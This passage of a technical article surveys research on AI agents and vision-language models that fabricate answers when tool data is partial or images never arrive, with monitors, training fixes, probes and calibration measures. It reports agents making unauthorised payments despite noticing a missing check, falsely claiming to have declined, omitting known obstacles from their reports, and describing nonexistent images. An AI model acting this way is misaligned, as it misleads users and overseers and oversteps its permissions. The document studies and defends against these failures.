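This supports a remedy that Sethi and colleagues propose but did not test, having software flag unsignalled failures before the model reads the result. The software first has to detect that the result is partial. For example, when the shop's staff ask for a list of returns, the tool could count the matching records separately. If the count is 340 and the list holds 100, the tool can fetch the rest or return an error that gives both numbers.

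Some agents can also repair the fault once they know about it. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file they could not read, DeepSeek-V4 answered 81.9% of those tasks correctly, up from 9.7%. Outside a test, however, someone may have restricted the file on purpose, so developers should be wary of giving agents that power.

### Why retrying is not the explanation

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that retried a failing tool more fabricated less often. Among runs in which the fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all.

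When the tool clearly denied access, the fabrication rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. Runs with partial data raise the fabrication rate of the low-retry group. Partial data arrives without an error, so these runs count as having no retries of a failing call, whatever the agent does. The higher rate in that group therefore doesn't show that agents should simply retry more.

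The researchers therefore counted repeats separately for partial and malformed data. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. They call this silent ingestion, meaning the agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives and bases its answer on it. The other 55 runs were too few to show whether repeating the call helps. Repeating it could hardly have repaired the data here, because the tool was set to return the same damaged data each time.

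### Remedies that miss truncated data

Kaynar and colleagues also removed the agents' written reasoning, added an instruction to be honest, and had a second system check the answers. The table's last column applies the running example's costs to their results, counting an honest failure as an abstention.

| Version of the agent | Right answers | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data | Points per run |
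|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% | −1.10 |
| Without written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% | −1.85 |
| With an honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% | −0.78 |
| With a monitor, final checks in code only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% | −0.66 |
| With the full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% | −0.41 |

Removing the reasoning left the share of right answers almost unchanged, so the extra fabrications replaced admissions of failure. A developer who turns reasoning off to save time or money may see no change in accuracy and still get many more false answers. An agent that writes out its reasoning can note that a result looks incomplete before using it, but it can't detect missing rows this way if the remaining ones look like a complete table.

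The honesty instruction told the agent to report unavailable data and never to state a value it had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication after a permission denial fell from 15% to 6%, but fabrication with partial data did not fall. This may be because an answer built from partial data can appear to comply with the instruction. In the revenue example, the agent got $32,000 by adding up rows that a tool had returned.

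The monitor was a second, stronger model combined with ordinary code. Once an error appeared, the model reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the agent submitted its final answer, the system made up to four checks:

1. For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if they differ.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of them is there.
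3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the system asks the agent to restate it.
4. The second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

A rejected agent can revise its answer and submit it once more, so a mistaken rejection need not lose a right answer.

Checking values in code is more reliable than asking a model whether an answer is fabricated. An early version of the monitor asked a model, and of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. Code can determine whether a number appears in a tool's output, which is enough to catch many fabrications.

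The code checks can't catch the $32,000 total. The recalculation uses the same incomplete rows and also gets $32,000, so the answer passes. The stronger model rarely ran, because it started only after an error and partial data doesn't produce one. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never acted.

The status line would probably miss this case too, though nobody has tested it. A model with no indication that rows are missing would treat half a table as a usable result, so nothing would prompt it to write FAILED.

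Checking for truncated data requires a number that the truncation did not affect, such as the original number of records or file length. A total from another system could also work, such as the payment processor's figure for the month's revenue. But a record count can't reveal that an API ignored a filter, because the API then returns a complete result for a different query.

All the averages in the table are below zero, so at the shop's costs these agents would have done better giving no answer whenever a tool failed. But the models differed widely. DeepSeek-V4 gave right answers in 67.6% of runs and fabricated in 5.5%, which works out to +0.18 points per run. Claude Haiku 4.5 would look similar on a test that counted only right answers, with 62.9%, but it fabricated in 19.0% of runs, which brings it to −1.08 points per run.

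The full monitor reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's right answers by 5.7 percentage points and its fabrications by 6.9. At the shop's penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the drop in fabrications far outweighs the loss of right answers. The monitor would stop being worthwhile only if the penalty were below about 0.83 points.

### Failing to notice, and failing to say

In the revenue example, the agent seems not to have noticed the missing rows. An agent can also notice an obstacle and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the company's newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

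In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the models' safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the models are "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If they knew about the obstacles, a clearer error message would not solve the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but an omission alone doesn't show an intention to deceive. An agent might leave out an obstacle because it found a workaround and judged the matter unimportant, though the person reading the report would still lack the same information.

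*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks given to 17 models. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to carry out the second, such as a broken tool or two records that disagree. An agent counts as abstaining only if it explicitly declines or asks for clarification.

Among the pairs whose normal version each model completed, GPT-5 correctly abstained in 100% of cases when a critical tool failed, Claude Opus 4.7 in 96.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 in only 31.0%. When two pieces of evidence conflicted, the figures were 37.7% for GPT-5 and 52.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. This fits the other studies, in that agents can recognise a failed tool more easily than they can detect a problem in their data on their own.

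For problems that emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the evidence had appeared in a tool result. The models may not always have recognised that evidence, but in some runs they clearly did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway.

In another 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no forbidden action but never said it was declining. Someone who had asked for a payment would not know whether it had gone through. In 2.6%, the agent carried out the action or gave the answer but claimed to have declined. A report at the end can't undo a payment, so the software should block the payment until any necessary check has succeeded.

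The log can help a team tell the two problems apart. If the model's input contained no evidence of the loss, the team has to change what the pipeline delivers. If the evidence was there, the team can check whether the agent commented on the problem in its reasoning, repeated the call or switched to another source. The absence of a comment is weaker evidence of whether the agent noticed, since written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer.

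Replaying the question with an explicit error in place of the faulty result is a more direct test. If the agent reports the failure this time, it probably didn't notice the original one. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, this kind of replacement reduced fabrication from 35.2% to 16.0%, so a little over half of the fabrications depended on the lack of a clear error signal. The rest may include ordinary mistakes as well as failures to report.

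If an agent doesn't notice a loss, the pipeline can make it easier to detect by returning an error status instead of an empty value, showing the number of records expected beside the number received, and leaving written reasoning switched on. If the agent notices the loss but doesn't mention it, it should be required to report it, through the status line or an instruction to list every file it could not open. OpenAI's experience with Codex suggests that such instructions help, but they still rely on the model to report the loss.

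The software can report signalled failures without the model's help, because it records every failed call. Suppose the shop's agent writes a quarterly summary of returns and the file for March is missing. The software can add "March returns: file not found" to the top of the summary, whatever the agent has written below.

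## Detecting a missing or wrong image

An image can go missing even when no tool call fails. Suppose a customer of the shop photographs a cracked laptop screen and asks whether the warranty covers it. The upload stops halfway, the application sends the question without the photo, and the model replies that the crack starts at the lower left corner and looks like impact damage. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) named such answers mirages and measured how often models produce them. The details of a mirage may all be plausible and its conclusion may even be right, but unlike a mistake about a real image, it isn't based on any image.

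### Descriptions of images that never arrived

The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They sent the questions, without images or extra instructions, to models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

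The details were specific and varied by model. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted exactly 98 people in a crowd and read out a Texas number plate.

The researchers then added a common evaluation instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With it, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction backfired, as did the instruction to rely on a tool's value in Sethi and colleagues' tests.

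The companies' chat products reported a missing image more often than the same models did through an API. But the advantage disappeared when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". An application might base that line on what the customer tried to attach rather than what it delivered, which would make a silent loss harder to notice.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching any, 200 times for each kind. The missing images were a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but the model named diseases more often in total, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The test covered only one model, and the prompt stated that there was one attachment and asked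 for a final diagnosis, which probably increased the number of diagnoses.

False reassurance is also dangerous. In the main test, GPT-5 wrote a formal report finding no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that did not exist.

### Accuracy that survives without the images

Models can keep most of their accuracy when images stop arriving, so accuracy is an unreliable way to detect the problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without them. The share varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

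Luck accounts for part of this, since random guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no benchmark, which is at least half of any model's score. The reported counts for three of the multiple-choice benchmarks also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47–55% of its accuracy on them, compared with 63–71% for GPT-5.1 and 71–75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the wording of the questions must have given away many of the answers.

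They also removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without its image, which left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 15.4%, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The 15.4% probably understates how well the model uses images, because the filter keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer and discards those a model guessed by luck.

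Mirages can lose points even when accuracy without images is high. If the running example's assistant kept 75% of its accuracy when a photo was missing, it would be right about 71% of the time. At a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, it would still lose about 1.9 points per answer on average. It would probably do worse with real customers, who don't supply a list of options.

### When the prompt declares the absence

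Asadi and colleagues removed the images from benchmark questions and tested GPT-5.1 with two prompts. One prompt was unchanged. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they disclosed the removal. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the disclosure in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

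This seems odd, since both prompts gave the model the same evidence about the right answer. According to the researchers, a model that is told to guess will reason cautiously from what the question explicitly states. Without that instruction, it behaves as if the image were there and makes up a description that fits the question. In doing so, it may draw on associations and patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess.

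Memory of the benchmarks might also contribute. The researchers found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that a familiar prompt helps a model use what it learned about such questions in training. An unfamiliar sentence about a missing image could have the opposite effect. The comparison covers only one model and can't distinguish between these explanations.

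Telling a model that an image is missing changes how it behaves, so an application that knows this should say so in the prompt. For the same reason, a team shouldn't use the model's accuracy when it is told about a missing image to estimate its accuracy when it isn't told. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that is told would abstain, because the prompt instructed it to guess.

The extra accuracy doesn't justify hiding from the model that its images are missing. When GPT-5.1 had no images and wasn't told they were missing, it answered about 44% of the microscopy questions correctly, far below the shop's 90% threshold.

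### Results across OpenAI's releases

OpenAI has published results from a similar test on several models. The test removes the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measures how often a model gives a deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the model responds as if it had seen the chart, whether or not it intended to deceive.

| Model | Deceptive answers, strict output rules | Deceptive answers, lenient output rules |
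|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% (rules not specified) | |
| GPT-5 | 9% (rules not specified) | |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 followed a change in training. OpenAI removed important content, such as an image, from requests it gave GPT-5 and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

The improvement did not last in GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly attributes that model's results to prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer". Like the yes-or-no format in Wen and colleagues' tests, these requirements leave the model no way to abstain. GPT-5.2's rate was lower under lenient rules but still well above GPT-5.1's, so strict formats are only part of the explanation.

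OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not include the missing-image test among its baseline safety evaluations. It reports that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing from a set of health conversations. This is a different skill, but it is another case in which a newer model did worse. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer versions were sometimes better and sometimes worse, so a team should test the exact version it uses.

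### Why ordinary training permits mirages

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to the training objective. They prove one part of their account, but another part rests on an assumption.

Let V be an image, Q a question about it and A the right answer. The training loss is the average of −log p(A | Q, V), where p(A | Q, V) is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and grows as it falls, so a confident wrong answer has a large loss.

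1. The lowest possible average loss is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when both the question and the image are known. A model reaches it by matching the true probabilities.
2. A model that ignores the image has only the question to go on. Its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known.
3. The difference between the two is H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V). This is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), the amount that the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer.

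Training rewards a model less for using images when the answers are easier to predict without them. Suppose the shop trains a model on customers' photos with the question "Is the screen cracked?", and the photos always settle the answer. If half the screens are cracked, a model that ignores the photos has an extra loss of 1 bit per question. But people mostly send such photos because something is broken. If 90% of the screens are cracked, the extra loss is only 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits.

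Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. They argue that training still favours the text at first, because developers usually build these systems on a language model that has already learned to predict answers from words.

This calculation can't fully explain mirages, since a model could read every image it receives and still invent one when none arrives. The other part of the explanation is that if every training example pairs a question with its proper image, the loss never measures what the model does with a blank image, a wrong image or no image. Two models that behave identically on the training data would have the same loss, even if one declines to answer when the image is missing and the other describes a melanoma.

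The loss therefore doesn't determine what the model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training data make likely for the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv.

Here p̂(v | q) is the model's implicit estimate of which images v accompany a question like q. If one kind of image dominates, the model answers roughly as if it had received that image. This is an unproven assumption, but it would explain the skew towards disease. People photograph moles that worry them, and medical collections contain many abnormal scans, so the likely image for a question about a mole is an alarming one.

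The assumption is hard to test from answers alone. If p̂ matches how often each image occurs with the question, the integral equals p(a | q), which is also the best prediction a model can make from the words alone. A model that averages over possible images would then give each answer as often as a model that uses only the words.

OpenAI's results offer some indirect support for the claim about missing supervision. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with images removed, and GPT-5 gave deceptive answers far less often than o3. However, the two models differ in many other ways.

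### Training on blank and wrong images

If the fault lies in what training leaves out, a developer can add it. Ahmed and colleagues' method, called TIDE, has two stages. The first adjusts the projector, the part that converts an image into a form the language model can use. It teaches the projector to match each question with its own image rather than with others. The second stage gives the language model each question four times:

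- with its valid image, where the target is the normal answer
- with a blank image, where the target is to say that the image is blank
- with a same-domain wrong image, such as another patient's chest X-ray, where the target is to say that it doesn't show what the question asks about
- with an other-domain wrong image, such as a receipt for a question about an X-ray, where the target is the same.

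They applied this to ten open models, repeating it on some with different random seeds, for a total of 15 trained versions. Each version answered 1,000 held-out questions in all four conditions. The mirage rate is the share of replies to blank or wrong images that treat the image as if it supported the question. A reply that points out the problem, or describes what a wrong image actually shows, doesn't count as a mirage.

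The mirage rate fell after training for every version, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, one model's rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% while its accuracy barely changed. Larger models had fewer mirages before training, but size alone did not remove them. Within one model family, the rate before training was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion.

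A second model, GPT-5.5, judged the replies using captions of the images. Measured against human labels, it found nearly all the mirages but also labelled many acceptable replies as mirages, so the true mirage rates are probably lower than the reported ones, both before and after training.

The average hides a large difference between kinds of image. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four seeds.

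| Image | Mirages before training | Mirages after training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Other-domain wrong | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Same-domain wrong | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Same-domain images were the hardest for every trained version. A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, but it has to find a mismatch between the image and the question to reject another patient's X-ray. Two human annotators also found same-domain cases harder, disagreeing on 46 of 140 replies to these images but only 13 of 140 replies to blank ones.

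A wrong image can still fit the question, as when a customer asks the shop's assistant "Does the warranty cover this?" and the assistant receives another customer's photo of a cracked laptop. As with a false zero from a database, only the pipeline can catch the error, for example by checking that the photo's upload record has the same order number as the conversation.

### Which training examples matter

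To find out what produced the improvement, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. They used a separate set of 500 questions for these tests.

| Training examples | Mirages, blank | Mirages, same-domain wrong | Mirages, other-domain wrong | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
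| Valid and blank | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Valid images with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning on valid images alone made mirages almost universal. Developers often adapt models this way, training them on their own images with correct answers. Accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, so an ordinary test would have shown only an improvement.

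Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages about blank images but barely reduced mirages about wrong ones. Training the model to refuse more generally didn't solve the problem either. The model in the last row of the table learned to decline questions that its valid image couldn't answer, but it still described most blank images as if they showed something.

The wrong images can be picked at random. When the researchers used random images instead of the two kinds, the overall mirage rate was 5.8%, compared with 6.1%. This makes the method easier to copy, because a developer can shuffle the images in an existing data set.

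The improvement came mainly from the second stage. Using only the first stage raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. The researchers also prove that a model that ignores images can't be optimal under a certain contrastive loss. But the proof doesn't explain the experimental results, because the first stage uses a different contrast, and a model trained with the contrast from the proof had about as many mirages as the original.

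### The price in false abstentions

After both training stages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B also declined to answer more often when the image was valid. Its false-abstention rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across random seeds. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, reached 44.3%. Seeds with fewer mirages tended to have more false abstentions, so the versions differ partly in how cautious they became.

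The running example gives a rough estimate of whether training is worthwhile. Suppose the shop loses 5% of its images, split equally among the three kinds of fault, and each avoided mirage becomes an abstention. At the average rates, training prevents about 18 mirages per 1,000 questions, which saves 89 points, but adds about 116 false abstentions, which loses 58 points. The net gain is about 31 points.

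If all the faults were swapped photos of the same kind, however, training would save only 33 points and leave the shop worse off. If they were all blank images, training would save 184 points, but a few lines of code that check for a missing or single-colour image could catch them with almost no false alarms. Training therefore helps most with clearly wrong images, which code can't easily recognise.

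A developer can also make a trained model abstain less often without retraining it. Ahmed and colleagues did this in one version by lowering the probability of the refusal's first word. On the development questions, false abstentions fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Under the running example's scoring, this setting is better by about 80 points per 1,000 questions.

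One alternative that needs no training is a gate, a separate program that blocks an image that doesn't match the question. On the model with the lowest original mirage rate, a gate based on SigLIP, which scores how well images and text match, allowed as few mirages as the trained version and caused slightly fewer false abstentions. But the trained version answered more valid questions correctly, 45.4% compared with 38.4%. On the held-out test, with false abstentions held equal, training led to fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the gate did in one.

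Instructing the original model to abstain reduced mirages to 7.0%, but it then declined to answer for 38.0% of valid images. Telling it to answer directly doubled its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised a trained version's rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This difference, together with GPT-5.2's difficulty with strict formats, is a strong reason to use training if an application needs short answers.

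### What probes of internal activations recover

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, might contain signs that an image is missing or unused, even if the model's answer doesn't mention the problem. Researchers can look for these signs by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of interest from the activations.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to study whether a model given an image had used it to answer or would have given the same answer without it. To label each answer, they ran the question again without the image. They labelled the original answer mirage-like if the two answers matched and had similar wording, and non-mirage-like if the model responded that it needed an image. They left out unclear cases.

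The main results come from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct. The researchers paired paraphrases of one question about one image that had received different labels, to stop linear probes, which add up weighted activations, from relying on the question's topic. The probes predicted the label with 57–75% accuracy from the models' main internal pathway, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers scored 45–67% on similar pairs. The activations seem to carry a modest signal beyond the wording.

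Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did much better, with 71–97% accuracy. But the labels came from the same two runs, so some of this accuracy is expected. An application that has already run the question both ways could just compare the two answers. Asadi and colleagues report that a system of heart-imaging models that made similar comparisons had no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy.

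These results do not show that the model itself detects a missing image. The model had the image when it gave the answers under study, so the probes predicted whether an answer depended on the image, not whether the image was present. The predictions also came from a separate classifier, and nothing indicates that the model used the same information to decide how to reply. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their findings as correlational and did not alter the activations to see whether the answers would change.

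Ahmed and colleagues trained another kind of probe on activations to recognise unsupported inputs and used it as a gate. It reduced the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 5.4%, but with 38.2% false abstentions. The activations therefore contained information about missing and wrong images that an outside detector could use, even though the original model usually answered anyway.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also hypothesize from the probe results that models fill in a false internal image in some mirages and rely on the words alone in others. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about medical scans. Another model judged that 98% of the mirage-like cases there needed the image, compared with about half in the other two benchmarks. For Ovis, the wording of the VQA-RAD questions also made the right answer slightly less likely on average, so the wording probably wasn't giving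 the answers away. These results fit the idea of a false image but don't establish it.

### How far this applies to missing text

The calculation about training loss also applies to text. If C is a retrieved passage, a model that ignores it has an extra loss of I(A; C | Q). This is small for a return period, which is fairly easy to guess, and large for a bank balance.

The argument about missing supervision applies less well to missing documents. Language models see many questions without documents in training, and the right response is often to answer from memory. So when a returns policy is missing, the input may resemble those for which training rewarded an answer. That could make the problem worse than for images, where training may have left the response undefined. A prompt that introduces a policy but doesn't include it is probably rarer in training, and closer to the case of a missing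 image.

In OpenAI's tests, the rate of deceptive answers about missing images rose sharply from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the rate after a browsing tool broke stayed almost the same (9.4% and 9.1%). A team therefore can't infer one rate from the other. The browsing tool returned an error, whereas nothing signalled that the image was missing, so the results don't isolate the effect of images.

Wrong images from the same domain closely resemble the misleading passages that Setiawan's models often accepted. Another patient's X-ray, like last year's returns policy, contains everything one would expect from the question.

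Ahmed and colleagues trained and tested only on images, so it is unknown whether their method works for text. A developer could build similar examples by pairing a question about laptop returns separately with an empty policy section, the policy on shoes, and another shop's returns policy. The other shop's policy would probably be the hardest to reject, and if it didn't name the shop it came from, the model would have no way to tell that it was the wrong policy.

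## Measuring whether confidence falls when context is lost

If neither the pipeline nor the model reports that context is missing, a confidence threshold can still stop the answer, but only if losing the context lowers the confidence score below the threshold. Developers usually test the score on questions that have their context, and those tests can't show whether it falls when the context is missing.

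### How an average hides the problem

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, a team sorts answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Bin m holds nₘ of the n answers, accₘ is the share of them that are right, and confₘ is their average score. For discrimination, with c₊ as the score of a random right answer and c₋ as that of a random wrong one,

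AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋).

The table shows both measures for four possible scores in the running example, where 950 questions have their context and 50 have lost it. The last column uses a threshold of 0.9.

| Score with context | Score without context | ECE, all questions | ECE, context missing | AUROC, all questions | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.0025 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
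| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.225 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.475 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.475 |

The constant score of 0.92 is almost perfectly calibrated overall, because 92.25% of answers are right. It understates accuracy by 0.03 when the context is present and overstates it by 0.52 when the context is missing. Questions with context are 19 times as common, so the two errors nearly cancel. A team that chose by overall ECE would prefer this score to the one in the third row, even though the third-row score earns more than twice as many points.

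AUROC detects the constant score but can't distinguish the second row from the third. Both rows rank the questions identically, but only the third falls below the threshold. Even the ideal score in the last row has an AUROC of only 0.68, because most errors occur on questions that have their context.

Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that a model which always outputs the average rate is calibrated but not necessarily accurate. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) gives a clinical example, using classifiers rather than language models to predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. One classifier had an overall ECE of about 2 percentage points but was badly miscalibrated on individual conditions, especially rare ones. Abstaining on the cases it was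 least sure of made it worse: its AUROC was 0.739 when it answered every case and averaged 0.705 when it could abstain. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the overall ECE to about 5 points, but also raised the average AUROC with abstention to 0.764.

### Requiring calibration in both cases

Among answers with a score of s, let a₁(s) be the accuracy of those that have their context, a₀(s) the accuracy of those that lack it, and w(s) the share that lack it. The score is calibrated overall if

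(1 − w(s)) a₁(s) + w(s) a₀(s) = s.

This equation constrains only the average of the two accuracies. With a constant score of 0.9225, accuracies of 95% and 40% satisfy it exactly.

For Chow's rule to work, the score must also be calibrated separately among questions with context and among questions without it. Suppose the system answers whenever the score s is above a threshold t. Without context, answering is worthwhile only if a₀(s) is also above t. If a₀(s) were lower than s, a threshold between the two would let through answers that the system should withhold, and if a₀(s) were higher, a threshold between them would withhold answers worth giving. The score therefore leads to the right decision at every threshold only if a₀(s) = s. The same argument for questions with context gives a₁(s) = s.

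With a single fixed threshold, the score only has to fall on the correct side of it, which is why 0.85 works in the table. A team can then treat any score below the threshold as an alarm from a loss detector and apply the earlier condition on hits and false alarms (f below about 0.53h in the running example). This test is cautious because low-scoring answers given with context are probably less accurate than average, so withholding them does less harm.

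The limit on detection also applies to confidence scores. If a score depends only on the model's input, its average can't differ between the intact and lost cases by more than the total variation distance between their inputs. To be calibrated in both cases, a score would have to average 0.95 when context is intact and 0.40 when it is lost, which requires a distance of at least 0.55. The distance was only 0.5 in the earlier example of a database's ambiguous zeros, so at these accuracies no score computed from that input could be calibrated in both cases.

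Measuring ECE on lost cases alone also takes more data than a team might expect. If 50 cases are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has five answers, and a perfectly calibrated score would still have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance. The gap between average confidence and accuracy across all 50 varies less by chance. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind called InfoECE. It groups answers by how much information the model had, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting every group equally. With two groups, intact and lost, the constant score of 0.92 has an InfoECE of 0.275, about a hundred times its ordinary ECE.

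### How each score is calculated

Suppose the returns policy is missing and the model answers "30 days". The token probability of this answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave each token. If "30" had a probability of 0.80 and "days" 0.99, the product is 0.79. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so developers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.89. Both scores measure how likely the wording was, so they can be high for a common return period even when the policy is missing from the input.

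Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. For P(True), the application shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token for "true". Both questions are about the answer, not the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues propose P(Sufficient), for which the application asks the model whether the information provided is enough to establish that this answer is the only correct one. A missing policy should lower P(Sufficient) even if the model's guess is right. For the same reason, P(Sufficient) could be low for a question about Dante's birthplace, which the model can safely answer from memory.

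Other scores compare repeated answers. Suppose the model answers ten times, with three replies of "30 days", three of "thirty days", three of "14 days" and one of "60 days". Agreement is the share that match the chosen answer, which is 30% by exact wording and 60% by meaning. Entropy measures the spread over all the answers. If answer k makes up a share pₖ of the samples,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Entropy is 0 when every sample agrees. Here it is 1.31 when answers are grouped by wording and 0.90 when they are grouped by meaning, as in semantic entropy. Some versions of semantic entropy also weight answers by token probability. These scores change when context is lost only if the model's guesses vary. If all ten samples say "30 days", agreement is 100% and the entropy is 0.

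A probe predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. If a developer trains the probe only on answers produced with their context intact, its training data contains no examples of lost context. The probe's results on its own training examples are also uninformative. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 and an ECE of at most 0.002 on the data used to fit it, and warns that these are not calibration figures.

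The last kind of score measures how much the context changes the answer. One version, which Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, use as part of a correction, processes the same answer with and without the context. At each token it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical. Another version comes from van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*. If H₀ is the entropy of sampled answers without context and H the entropy with it, the share of uncertainty that the context resolves is

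ρ = (H₀ − H) / H₀,

or 0 if that is negative. If the entropy falls from 1.5 to 0.3, ρ is 0.8. If the policy never arrived, the two runs have almost the same input and ρ is near 0. But ρ is also 0 when the model already knows the answer, and it can be close to 1 when a wrong document convinces the model. It can reveal that context contributed nothing, but not that the context was wrong, so it needs a second signal beside it, much as the sufficiency label needed the model's confidence.

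| Score | Extra model calls per question | What can keep it high after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None, if the service reveals token probabilities | A common answer, such as "30 days" |
| Stated confidence | None if requested with the answer, otherwise one | A habit of stating high numbers |
| P(True) | One short call | A plausible answer |
| P(Sufficient) | One short call | Irrelevant text that the model takes for evidence |
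| Agreement or entropy | One per sample, often 5 to 20 | The same guess in every sample |
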